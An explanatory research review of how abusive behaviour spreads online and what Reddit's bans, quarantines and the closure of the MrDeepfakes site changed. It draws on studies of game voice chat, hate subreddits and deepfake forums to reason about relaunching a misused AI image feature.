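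### Abuse between players

Morrier and colleagues estimated how strongly toxic speech spreads between teammates, using recordings of voice chat from Call of Duty: Warzone in which software had detected harassment and hate speech during September and October 2023. To isolate one player's effect on a teammate, they looked at how often that player used toxic speech in matches with other people, since that habit could not be a reaction to the match being studied.

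To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose players whom the game pairs with habitual abusers have a toxic partner in 10% of matches, and other players never do. If the first group use toxic speech themselves in 0.4% of matches and the second group in 0.1%, the difference is 0.3 percentage points. Only a tenth of the first group's matches had a toxic partner, so the effect of having one is ten times that difference, or 3 percentage points.

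The real estimate was 2.9 percentage points for strangers paired by the game and 7.4 for all pairs, including friends. Both are about 28 times the average rate of toxic speech in their group, which is why Morrier and colleagues call toxicity viral. That word is misleading, because the effect is far too small for toxicity to keep growing within matches by itself. If 100 players became toxic for reasons of their own, they would draw in about three partners if they were playing with strangers, or about seven across all pairs.

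A second study is stronger in one respect. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025), in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*, measured each player's habits only from earlier matches, so that the current match could not have affected them. They also had records of who was exposed to the speech. In Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, exposure to one toxic player raised the chance of using toxic speech in the same match by these amounts, from an average below 0.1%:

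| Source of the toxic speech | If the player's team won | If it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 5.5 points | 13.8 points |
| Teammate assigned by the game | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Teammate the player had chosen to play with | 59.9 points | 69.5 points |

The figures for assigned teammates are close to the earlier estimate for strangers, which makes both more believable. The figures for chosen teammates are less certain, because people may invite a foul-mouthed friend when they already feel like being abusive, and the method can't fully rule this out. Exposure records were also missing for about a third of the toxic speech. Undercounting exposure makes each recorded case look more influential, so the true effects could be about a third smaller throughout the table. Friends probably do influence each other more than strangers do, but these data can't support an estimate as precise as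 60 or 70 points.

Toxic speech also drove people away. After a lost match, exposure to a toxic opponent delayed a player's next match by about 61 hours, compared with an average gap between matches of about four hours. If abuse similarly drove well-behaved users away from an AI feature, the misuse rate could rise without anyone copying the abuse.

### Seeing, suffering and learning how

Seeing abuse affects people most clearly when it happens right in front of them as they act. Seeing it in a broad feed has a weak effect, and in Kim and Tsvetkova's study it had no apparent effect on players unless they had also lost to a cheater. Being a victim of abuse seems to matter more than seeing it. Toxic opponents affected players much more than toxic strangers on their own team did, especially after a defeat. Morrier and colleagues think players retaliate after losing, but the recordings do not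 show whom the insults were aimed at, so this remains an interpretation.

Most people who see a faked picture of a stranger have not been harmed themselves. A pupil whose classmates fake a picture of them has been, and could retaliate with the same tool, so their position is closer to that of a player who loses to a cheater. If victims are more likely to join in, misuse should spread faster within groups whose members target one another than among strangers on a public feed. Friends' influence on each other would also make it spread faster within these groups. None of these studies looked at AI tools, so this is a prediction.

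These studies also don't measure the effect of one person teaching another how to break a rule. Comment studies can't, because everyone already knows how to write an insult. Cheating in a game does take special software, but a player who watches a cheater learns that the software exists, not where to get it. That may be one reason why watching alone had so little effect. With an AI feature, a user who explains a method could enable people who were already willing to misuse it. In that case, the results on seeing rule-breaking and being harmed by it may understate how far misuse can spread.

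Most of the measured effects are short-lived. On CNN.com, users who had drawn their first complaint were more likely than similar users to draw another in their next discussion (4.6% compared with 2.1%). The risk was highest within five minutes and declined after that. The difference was much smaller for people who had taken part in a thread where someone else drew a complaint (2.2% compared with 1.7%). The Call of Duty estimates cover a single match. In the cheating study, the researchers chose the seven-day window, so it doesn't show how long the influence lasted.

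When a feature has been gone for weeks, users' immediate urge to copy misuse should have faded, though they may still remember how to misuse the feature and believe that many others did. Any new wave of copying would have to start from misuse that people see after the relaunch, so the first days of the public feed are especially important.

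## What did Reddit's bans and quarantines change?

If people copy the misuse they see, a company could try to slow its spread by closing the places where they see it. Reddit has done this many times. The site consists of subreddits, which are communities organized by topic and run by volunteer moderators. A ban shuts the subreddit but usually leaves its members' accounts open.

Banning a subreddit doesn't stop its members from misbehaving, since they can still post insults in other subreddits. It is more like closing a forum where people share abusive AI images than withdrawing the tool that makes them. Reddit has also banned a community focused on AI, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, in December 2025.

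### The 2015 ban

In June 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers shared photographs of overweight people to ridicule them. In August it banned r/CoonTown, a racist subreddit with over 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied whether their members behaved the same way elsewhere on Reddit after the bans.

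The researchers first needed a way to find hate speech among about 670 million posts. A program compared each banned subreddit with a random sample of Reddit and picked the 100 words most characteristic of that subreddit. Some of these words had little to do with hate, including the subreddits' own names and words such as "IQ" and "cellulite" that also appear in innocent posts. Two people therefore read ten examples of each word in use and judged whether it was mostly used as hate speech, and a third person broke ties. That left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

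The researchers next chose comparison users. They counted anyone with at least five posts in a banned subreddit as a member, then listed 200 other subreddits that many members also used. They matched each member with the most similar person who posted in those subreddits but not in the banned ones, based on account age, number of posts and karma, the score a user's comments earn from other users' votes. The matched users were about as active and established as the members, but not necessarily as hateful.

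| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate members | Their matches | r/CoonTown members | Their matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 22,211 | 22,211 | 3,347 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, more of their members left the site than matched users did. The r/fatpeoplehate members who left mostly stopped posting, while those from r/CoonTown more often deleted their accounts. Members who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as their matches did.

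Before the ban, members used hate words far more often than the matched users did. Among members who stayed, this gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown, the source of the paper's headline figure of at least 80%. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers picked random pairs of similar subreddits, pretended that Reddit had banned those instead, and repeated the calculation. At most about 3% of these trials produced a fall as large as the real one.

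### The subreddits that received the members

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also found 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting after the ban, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members did. The r/fatpeoplehate members went mostly to subreddits about games and television, or to r/RoastMe, where people post pictures of themselves for others to mock. Many r/CoonTown members went to subreddits with a reputation for racism, such as r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

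Across these subreddits, neither the arrivals nor the existing users began to use significantly more hate words. This is weak evidence against contagion. Thousands of people with a history of abuse joined new communities, but they didn't bring much hate speech with them, so the existing users had little to copy.

Members also created replacements, such as r/fatpeoplehate1, right after the ban. Reddit banned some of these, and others died out within weeks. The study therefore measured the effect of a ban that Reddit kept enforcing. A company that closed one forum and ignored its replacements might get a worse result.

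### Changed people or a lost meeting place?

The fall of at least 80% is measured from figures that cover everything members wrote on Reddit before the ban, including their posts in the banned subreddits. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that this mixes the removal of a forum with a change in its members' behaviour. The fall therefore does not mean that members became 80% less hateful in the places they still visited.

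Suppose someone writes 100 posts a month. The 50 in a hateful subreddit contain ten slurs in total, and the 50 elsewhere contain one. After Reddit bans the subreddit, the person writes all 100 posts elsewhere and still uses one slur per 50 posts there, or two in all. The total falls from 11 to two, or by 82%, even though the person behaves in each place as before.

This would still be a good result for Reddit, because members did not bring the hate speech to their new communities. But if they behaved better only because of where they were, reopening the old communities might bring back their old habits. A company that plans to bring back an AI feature together with its public feed would face the same risk.

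### The mass ban of 2020

On 29 June 2020, in the weeks after the murder of George Floyd, Reddit tightened its rules on hate and banned about 2,000 subreddits. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones, defined as people who had commented at least once a month from December 2019 to March 2020.

The study compared only what users of the banned subreddits wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, so closing the forums couldn't lower the figures by itself. Of those who had been active elsewhere on Reddit, 15.6% never commented again. The others' comments became 6.6% less toxic on average, according to software that scores how rude or hateful a text is.

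In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) added a comparison group of 16,955 regulars from three large subreddits, r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. This reduced the estimated fall in toxicity to 4.1%, so more than a third of the fall originally estimated was probably not caused by the ban.

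Di Lizia and Shevchenko analysed nearly every public comment on Reddit in 2020, more than two billion. They identified 112 of the banned subreddits and, like Cima and colleagues, looked only at what those subreddits' members wrote elsewhere on Reddit. Members used about 20% fewer slurs after the ban.

Part of this fall could have come from members moving to politer subreddits. To check, Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared members with other people commenting under the same post, and then in the same thread. The effect shrank, but most of it remained. Stricter moderation in those subreddits can't easily explain it either, because that would have affected everyone in the thread. This is the best evidence that a ban can change how people behave in places that stay open.

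However, slur use fell by about as much among people who had rarely visited the banned subreddits as among those who had spent much of their time there. If the forums had been teaching members to use slurs, the heaviest users should have changed most. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that the effect depends on whether people were exposed at all, rather than on how much. Alternatively, something else in the summer of 2020 may have affected everyone who took an interest in these subjects.

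### Did the 2020 ban drive people away?

Cima and colleagues found that 15.6% of the banned subreddits' regulars stopped commenting, compared with 1.8% of users in their comparison group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko, however, found no difference in departures between members and other users. Differences in which users they studied probably explain much of the disagreement.

Cima and colleagues' figures imply that the comparison users had each written about 1,090 comments outside their three subreddits in the seven months before the ban. The banned subreddits' regulars had written about 500 each outside theirs. People who comment twice as much are less likely to go silent for seven months whatever Reddit does, so 1.8% is too low a benchmark. Di Lizia and Shevchenko could instead understate departures among the most committed users, because they counted everyone who had commented even once in a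 banned subreddit in early 2020, about 189,000 people, including many casual visitors.

The 2015 study is a better guide because it matched members with equally active users. It found that the ban caused an extra 11% of r/fatpeoplehate members and an extra 4% of r/CoonTown members to stop posting.

### Differences between communities

*When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2021) studied the same 15 subreddits but separated the 100 most active members of each from a random sample of 1,000 others. It tracked how much people commented in the 60 days before and after the ban, and how often they used their old community's 100 most distinctive words. These words are a sign of belonging and need not be hateful, just as "slapshot" is typical of a hockey forum.

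In every subreddit, the most active members reduced their commenting more than the others did. A random sample of members could therefore make a ban look ineffective even if it had silenced the people who wrote most.

The communities also differed from one another. Users of dark-humour subreddits carried on much as before. In the extreme right-wing subreddits, the typical top user's activity dropped to less than a third of its earlier level. The use of in-group words in these communities fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on the following scale, where *b* is the share of a user's words that were in-group words before the ban and *a* is the share afterwards:

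change = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Trujillo and colleagues call this decrease modest, but the scale makes it look smaller than it is. A score of −0.2 means the share fell by a third, and −0.3 means it fell by 46%. Each category contained only two to four subreddits, however, so the pattern may not hold for other subreddits of the same type.

One of the smallest effects was on r/The_Donald, whose members barely changed their behavior. This is poor evidence about bans, because Reddit had already stopped most people from starting discussions there in February 2020, and the subreddit was almost empty when it was banned in June.

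Di Lizia and Shevchenko also found that the left-wing users most involved in the banned subreddits wrote about 15% more comments elsewhere after the ban, while their right-wing counterparts did not write more. The fall in slurs came mainly from right-wing users, who wrote fewer antisemitic, homophobic and transphobic comments. The increase in commenting is hard to reconcile with Trujillo and colleagues' finding that top users became less active, but the two studies define their most involved users differently. Trujillo and colleagues took the 100 people who commented most in each subreddit, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko took the quarter of members who made the largest share of their comments in banned subreddits.

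### A minority who got worse

Even within one community, a fall in average toxicity can hide users who became more toxic. In both of Cima and colleagues' analyses, 5% of users became at least 70% more toxic after the ban. This is compatible with an overall fall of 4.1%. For example, if 95 of 100 equally toxic users became 8% less toxic and the other five became 70% more toxic, the average would fall by 4.1%.

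The first of these analyses attributes the increases to the ban, but it had no comparison group. Some people become much more toxic over any seven months, for reasons such as an election or a personal crisis. A few bad-tempered comments can also produce a 70% increase in someone who was rarely rude before. The ban probably caused some of the increases, but it likely made fewer than 5% of people more toxic.

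The users who became more toxic did limited damage. Cima and colleagues found that most of them did not comment much more or get much more response from others. The risk would be greater with an AI image tool, since one resentful user can make hundreds of abusive pictures without needing anyone to reply. A provider that reported only average misuse per account after a relaunch could miss such a user.

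### Quarantine and newcomers

Reddit can also quarantine a subreddit, a milder measure that removes it from search results, recommendations and the page of popular posts. Visitors see a warning and have to confirm that they want to continue. Members can still read and post.

Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied two large cases. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist subreddit with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018. It did the same to r/The_Donald, which had over 750,000, in June 2019. The researchers compared the 180 days before each quarantine with the 180 days after, using an interrupted time series:

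| Change after quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New people posting | −79.5% | −58.2% |
| Number of posts | −52.4% | +3.7% |
| Use of misogynistic or racist words | No significant change | No significant change |

The number of newcomers fell sharply in both r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, although some people had expected the publicity to attract curious visitors. The quarantines may not explain the whole fall, because newcomers also fell in the 100 similar subreddits tracked for each case, by averages of about 32% and 41% in the two groups. If those falls had other causes, the quarantines themselves reduced newcomers by roughly 65–70% in r/TheRedPill and 30–40% in r/The_Donald. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest instead that the quarantines also discouraged people from joining related communities, in which case the quarantines caused the full fall in each subreddit.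 Either way, the number of newcomers fell more in both subreddits than was typical of the similar ones.

The language result also needs care because it is a rate. In r/TheRedPill, misogynistic words were as common in the average post as before, but members wrote about half as many posts, so the volume of misogyny there roughly halved. In r/The_Donald, neither the rate nor the volume fell noticeably.

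Cima and colleagues cite another study of r/The_Donald, by Shen and Rosé, which also found that the quarantine did not meaningfully change how members engaged with the subreddit.

### Why members can stay the same

The way quarantine works helps explain why it affects newcomers more than members. Someone who has never heard of a subreddit usually finds it through a search, a recommendation or a popular post, and quarantine removes all three. Subscribers already know where it is, and once past the warning they find the same moderators and the same people praising the same posts. In the terms Cialdini and colleagues used for norms, quarantine changes neither what members see others do nor what they think others approve of.

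Reddit had hoped that quarantine would also make members reconsider. It told r/TheRedPill's moderators that the subreddit would have to show a sustained reduction in misogyny to leave quarantine. This gave the community a reason to improve, but individual members had little to gain by restraining themselves, because one person's posts would hardly affect Reddit's decision.

A community that attracts fewer newcomers will shrink, but slowly. For example, a hypothetical subreddit with 10,000 active members might lose 5% of them each month and gain 500 new ones. If a quarantine cut recruitment by 80%, to 100 people a month, the subreddit would still have about 7,900 active members after six months and about 4,300 after two years. A six-month study would miss most of that decline.

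Losing newcomers could also make a community more extreme, if the people who would have joined are milder than existing members. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also worry that isolation may shelter members from outside disagreement and push them towards harsher views. They found no sign of this in their word counts, but some people take a later study of r/The_Donald as evidence for it.

For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent to a quarantine would be to leave a feature working but remove it from menus and stop showing its results in a public feed. The Reddit cases suggest that this would keep many new users from finding the feature but do little about people who already misuse it. The cases can't show whether a warning alone would be enough, because Reddit always introduced the warning and the loss of promotion together.

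### Three measures against r/The_Donald

Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019. In February 2020 it removed several moderators and allowed only approved users to start new discussions, and in June 2020 it banned the subreddit. Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, measured the effects of the quarantine and the February changes on 2,239 core users, who had posted every week for 30 weeks before the quarantine. They were about 1% of the subreddit's users but wrote more than half of its comments.

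Trujillo and Cresci had no similar subreddit to compare with r/The_Donald, so they used a statistical model to forecast what would have happened without each step, based on the pattern before it. After the quarantine, core users wrote 27% fewer comments in r/The_Donald than forecast, and all users together wrote 11% fewer. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found a slight increase in posting after the same quarantine. The results probably differ because Chandrasekharan and colleagues estimated the immediate change, when many members were posting about the quarantine itself, while Trujillo and Cresci averaged over 30 weeks.

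Core users' comments also became less toxic right after the quarantine. Toxicity then climbed, and about six months later it was higher than before the quarantine. Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine strongly increased toxicity in the long term, which would fit the worry about isolation.

Their numbers support only a weaker claim, that the quarantine's effect on how people wrote wore off within months. Toxicity had already been rising before the quarantine and might have reached the same level without it. Over the whole 30 weeks, the share of severely toxic comments was about 6% below the forecast. Core users also wrote 27% fewer comments, so the number of severely toxic ones was about a third lower than it would otherwise have been.

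The restriction in February 2020 had a stronger effect. Activity in r/The_Donald stopped within weeks, and many members left for a site of their own. On the rest of Reddit, the number of core users who commented on a typical day was 21% below the forecast. The share of their comments that were severely toxic rose by 3.3%, from about 9.5% to 9.8%, and the result was similar when Trujillo and Cresci left out the period of the George Floyd protests. Because core users also wrote slightly fewer comments, the number of severely toxic ones hardly changed.

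The news that core users shared elsewhere on Reddit changed more. The proportion from unreliable outlets rose from 67% before the quarantine to 72% after it and 75% after the restriction. Trujillo and Cresci count this among the unwanted side effects of Reddit's measures, but here they only compared periods and did not use a forecast. A pandemic and a presidential campaign began during the same months, and either could have changed what people read and shared.

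### What word lists miss

Most of these studies count words from a list, so they can miss hatred expressed in other words. A list drawn from posts before a ban can't include terms that members invent or adopt afterwards, and a change of vocabulary would then look like an improvement.

To test the word lists in their quarantine study, Chandrasekharan and colleagues read 100 posts from each subreddit, all containing a listed word. They judged 87 of the r/TheRedPill posts misogynistic and 82 of the r/The_Donald posts racist. The lists therefore raise few false alarms. But the test didn't include posts without a listed word, so it can't show how much hate speech the lists miss.

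In the 2015 study, the gap in word use between r/CoonTown members and their matches shrank by 81% when the researchers counted only words that people had judged hateful, but by 59% when they used the full automatic list of 100 words. The longer list included words such as "IQ" that often appear in racist arguments but are harmless elsewhere. Former members may have kept using these words innocently, or they may have dropped the slurs and kept making the same arguments in politer language.

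After the 2020 ban, members used 20% fewer slurs, but their comments were only 4.1% less toxic according to software that scores whole comments. The software counts any kind of rudeness, which could explain the gap. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite tweets that insult American politicians without hate speech but still get a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1. The gap could also mean that members replaced slurs with milder insults.

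Di Lizia and Shevchenko think coded language is unlikely to explain the fall in slur use, because the ban was sudden and members would have found it hard to agree on new words. They also found that slur use fell gradually and levelled off only after about ten weeks, which they read as the old forums' influence wearing off. But ten weeks is also long enough for people to learn which words to avoid, so the timing fits both explanations.

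A more basic problem with using word lists to study r/fatpeoplehate is that they miss images. The community existed to share photographs, and a former member who posted a cruel picture with a bland caption would not have raised the count. A provider that judged an AI image tool by the words in users' requests would have the same problem. It would do better to check a random sample of the pictures.

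Despite these faults, the lists are good enough to support the main findings. Slurs are harmful in themselves, so it is better if people use fewer of them even if their opinions stay the same. The faults also can't easily explain the drop in newcomers after the quarantines, because the researchers measured that drop by counting accounts.

### What a single site cannot show

Studies of one site lose track of people who leave it. This matters for Reddit's 2020 ban because, in 14 of the 15 subreddits that Cima and colleagues examined, the people who left Reddit afterward had been more toxic than those who stayed.

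Suppose the leavers had written 20% of the group's toxic comments outside the banned subreddits, and those who stayed then wrote 4.1% fewer. The group's toxic comments on Reddit would fall by about 23%. Across the internet, the fall would be only about 3% if the leavers carried on exactly as before on another site, or the full 23% if they gave up posting altogether. Reddit's own data can't show which is closer to the truth.

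Researchers also can't be sure that someone who abandons an account has left Reddit. A user could behave well on an old account and open a new one for abuse, and a study that follows accounts would record that user as reformed. The 2015 study partly guards against this error. In the subreddits that received former members, the researchers also counted hate words from everyone who had never posted in the banned subreddits, a group that would include such new accounts, and found no significant rise. They would have missed new accounts that went to other parts of Reddit.

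## Where do users go when a tool or community is closed?

Reddit's records show that some members of banned subreddits left the site, but not what they did next. Researchers have to watch the places where users might go to find out whether a closure reduces misuse or only moves it. The best study of this kind on AI misuse covers what happened after the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made sexual pictures and videos of real people who did not consent to them.

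### Three forums after MrDeepfakes closed

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May. Its operators said a "critical service provider" had cut the site off.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They call two of them Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. The third is 4chan, a large anonymous forum, where they studied a board for requests to find or make sexual images.

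The study used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. It compared each section that hosts fakes with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same forum. A general rise in the forum's traffic should affect both, so it should not distort the result.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week | When the change began | Rank among all sections tested |
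|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | +737 | +111 | Mid-March, before the vote | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 | Contributors at once, posts from mid-June | 1st of 51 (posts), 1st of 56 (contributors) |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | No usable estimate | No clear change | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | No usable estimate | No clear change | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous | After the vote | 1st of 10 |

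The ranks come from repeating the calculation for the other sections. A section ranks first if no other section diverged as sharply from its own mix. The 4chan comparison included only nine other sections, so even a first-place rank would occur by chance one time in ten.

These increases are large. In the fakes section of Website A, the extra posts equal about half the weekly average of roughly 1,500 over the whole study. They equal about a third of the weekly average on the 4chan board and an eighth on Website B. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 posts that opened discussions on the 4chan board, and 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates, colleagues and girlfriends.

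The increases are too large to have come only from former MrDeepfakes contributors. Over seven years, 1,880 people posted about 48,700 times on that site, or about 130 times a week. If all of them had moved to Website A and kept up that pace, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase there. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, though, and people who had only watched may have started to post or make requests elsewhere. "Newly active" contributors also include anyone who had been inactive for two months, so some were old users coming back.

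Better AI tools are another likely cause of the rise. They would increase posting in sections for fakes but not in sections for ordinary pornography, so comparison with a mix of ordinary sections cannot correct for their effect. The study is therefore good evidence that the law and the closure did not visibly reduce posting on these forums, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise. It also counts posts, not views, so it can't show whether fewer people came across deepfakes after a well-known site closed.

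### Why the two shocks cannot be separated

The vote might have frightened people into stopping, while the closure might have sent them to other forums. If the vote had removed 200 posts a week from Website A and the closure had added 937, the result would be the observed 737 extra posts, the same as if the vote had done nothing and the closure had added 737. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a forum affected by only one of the events, but both affected all three forums within a week. The vote may also have caused the closure, if the service provider left because of the new law, but nobody has confirmed this.

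A third event may also have affected posting on Website A. Many websites had to complete a risk assessment under Britain's Online Safety Act by 16 March, and posting on Website A began to rise above its mix at about that time. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of their analysis to 16 March, the break became much sharper. Some users may have changed forums because they expected stricter rules. MrDeepfakes closed seven weeks later, so its closure did not start the rise.

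The 4chan result has a different problem because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April, and posting didn't return to its earlier trend until about 19 May. The researchers compared requests with other posts while both were recovering, and requests may simply have recovered faster.

The study also can't show what the Act does when the authorities enforce it, because it tested how people react to the announcement of a law. Websites did not have to remove images on request until May 2026, eight months after the data end, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on any of the three forums.

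Their result resembles what happened after the United States passed a law against sex trafficking in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks, and within months sites outside American jurisdiction had more advertisements and visitors.

### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes in February 2018. The subreddit had more than 91,000 subscribers when it was banned, according to BBC figures cited in The Week's *Deepfakes*.

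Members of r/deepfakes expected Reddit's ban. Twitter and Pornhub had already prohibited deepfakes, and Vice reported that users were setting up new communities on other platforms before Reddit acted. Reddit closed some older subreddits at the same time, including r/CelebFakes, where people had shared edited photographs of celebrities for years. The person who first published AI-made pornographic videos of this kind had posted them in r/CelebFakes. The community therefore existed before AI gave it a better tool, and people who wanted the results gathered first in a new subreddit and then on a dedicated site.

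The timing suggests that the closure pushed users elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many moved. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) warns that talk of another platform does not prove that identifiable users went there. The 91,000 subscribers also can't be compared directly with the 1,880 people who posted on MrDeepfakes, because most subscribers probably browsed without posting.

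The move from Reddit to MrDeepfakes made later intervention harder. Reddit had advertisers, other users and a reputation to protect, and it gave way to public pressure. MrDeepfakes was dedicated to deepfakes and stayed open for seven years, until a supplier withdrew.

### People who teach newcomers

Members of a community keep their skills after their meeting place closes. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines how people pass those skills on, using 282,154 comments from another part of 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six subreddits, all written between June and November 2025.

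Only 1.3% of comments on 4chan came from users classed as educators, who answer questions and share tools or instructions. But their influence may be larger than their share of comments. Among users who posted under a name, 71 started sharing their own sexual deepfakes after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them (56%) had been in contact with an educator before they shared any.

This is some of the first evidence on teaching, which the studies of comment sections and online games could not measure. It does not show that educators create new misusers, because Medeiros and colleagues do not compare the 56% with the share among users who never started making images. If that share was also 56%, contact with an educator made no visible difference. People who have already decided to make images are also more likely to ask for help. Named users wrote only about 4% of the comments, and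 the anonymous users who wrote the rest may behave differently.

On the same forum, Medeiros and colleagues found that 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one. The true number is probably higher, since their software missed some replies, but most people who asked seem to have got nothing. That gives them a reason to learn to make the image themselves, though they could also give up or pay for a commercial service.

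In May 2025 Civitai, a large public library of AI image models, changed its rules and removed models that imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools and guides on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which they read as a possible sign that users had moved there from Civitai. However, their data start in June, so they can't compare these months with the period before the removal.

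The effect was clearer when a commercial service changed its referral terms. Many such services give users free credits for recruiting others, and two thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned one of these services also posted a recruitment link. In October 2025, the company behind the most-mentioned service reserved the right to cancel those credits. Mentions of the service then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to competitors, but the fall suggests that much of the promotion had depended on the reward.

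### Communities that move to their own websites

Communities that rebuild elsewhere usually lose most of their members on the way. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two that left Reddit for websites of their own. Members of r/The_Donald moved after Reddit restricted posting there in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, moved after Reddit banned it in November 2017. The researchers fitted a trend line to the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, and measured the jump between them:

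| Change at the move (percentage of the earlier average) | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| People posting each day | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Newcomers a day | −78 (−30%) | −215 (about −150%) |
| Daily posts per active person | +1.1 (+31%) | +7.4 (+123%) |

The drop of 777 daily posters is more than 100% of the pre-ban average of about 670 because r/Incels had been growing quickly. The trend had reached roughly 900 by the time Reddit acted, so well over 100 people were still posting each day after the drop.

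Average posts per user rose after the move because casual members had stayed behind. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the same usernames on Reddit and on the new sites. The users they matched had already been far more active than other members while on Reddit. After the move, these users typically posted less than before, by about 43% for r/The_Donald and 31% for r/Incels.

Activity fell most among the users who had posted most, to about a quarter of its earlier level. Some of that drop would be expected even if the forum had not moved, because people selected for an unusually busy four months tend to be less busy in the next four.

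One of two cases supports the worry that such communities become more extreme. On the site that replaced r/The_Donald, the share of toxic posts about the group's favourite targets, such as Democrats, jumped by 42% and then gradually fell. On the r/Incels site, it did not change significantly. Even the r/The_Donald community probably produced fewer toxic posts overall, because its number of posts fell by 55%. If the 42% increase had applied to all posts, the community would have produced about 36% fewer toxic posts a day.

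These two cases probably overstate how well a typical banned community survives. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose them partly because their leaders had organised the move. The moderators of r/The_Donald built a backup site after the 2019 quarantine and advertised it on Reddit for months. A community without such leaders, or without warning, may scatter.

Shared beliefs may also help a community survive. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which describes a dataset of moderation decisions, notes that many members of certain banned subreddits rebuilt their communities on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, and often kept their usernames. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* recounts how Monti and colleagues compared two of these groups, r/fatpeoplehate and the QAnon conspiracy theory forum r/greatawakening. Only part of each group moved, but the QAnon group held together better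 and restored more of its old social ties.

People arriving from Reddit may also have changed Voat. According to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), average toxicity in Voat's general-interest communities rose from 0.12 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 as they arrived. It levelled off after Reddit banned the QAnon forums in September 2018. Few newcomers became central figures, so a takeover by newcomers does not explain the rise. On Reddit, by contrast, the subreddits that received members of r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown showed no significant rise in hate words. Stricter moderation on Reddit may explain the difference, but so may other changes on Voat during those years.

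### Behaviour that users bring back

Some people join the new site and keep using the old one. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, tested whether these people bring worse behaviour back to Reddit, an effect often called spillback. They studied former members of r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender people. They matched usernames to find 1,478 people who were active on both Reddit and the site that replaced their subreddit. They paired each with a similar member who seemed to have stayed only on Reddit, and compared the two groups for 18 weeks before and after Reddit acted against the subreddits.

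Toxicity on Reddit rose in both groups, but more among those who also used the new site. The extra increase was 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. The gap kept widening by about 2% a week for r/The_Donald, but the researchers found no such widening for r/Incels, perhaps because its members still had a successor forum on Reddit.

It is hard to be sure that the new sites caused this. Russo and colleagues compared each person with their own earlier behaviour, which removes the influence of stable traits, such as political views, but not of changes in mood. Someone who grew angrier about the ban might both join the new site and become ruder on Reddit. The timing offers some support for a causal effect, since the gap grew faster from about the eighth week, when most of these people first posted on the new site. But growing anger could produce the same pattern.

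The finding that both groups became more toxic also conflicts with the studies of the 2020 mass ban, which found that toxicity fell slightly on average. Those studies covered more communities and left out what members had written in the banned subreddits, so they are a better guide to the average effect of a ban. Russo and colleagues' comparison of the two groups could still be right.

Spillback also involves few people. For r/The_Donald, 1,016 users qualified, under 2% of the members Russo and colleagues started with. Others probably changed their names and escaped detection, but the effect on Reddit as a whole is likely to be small.

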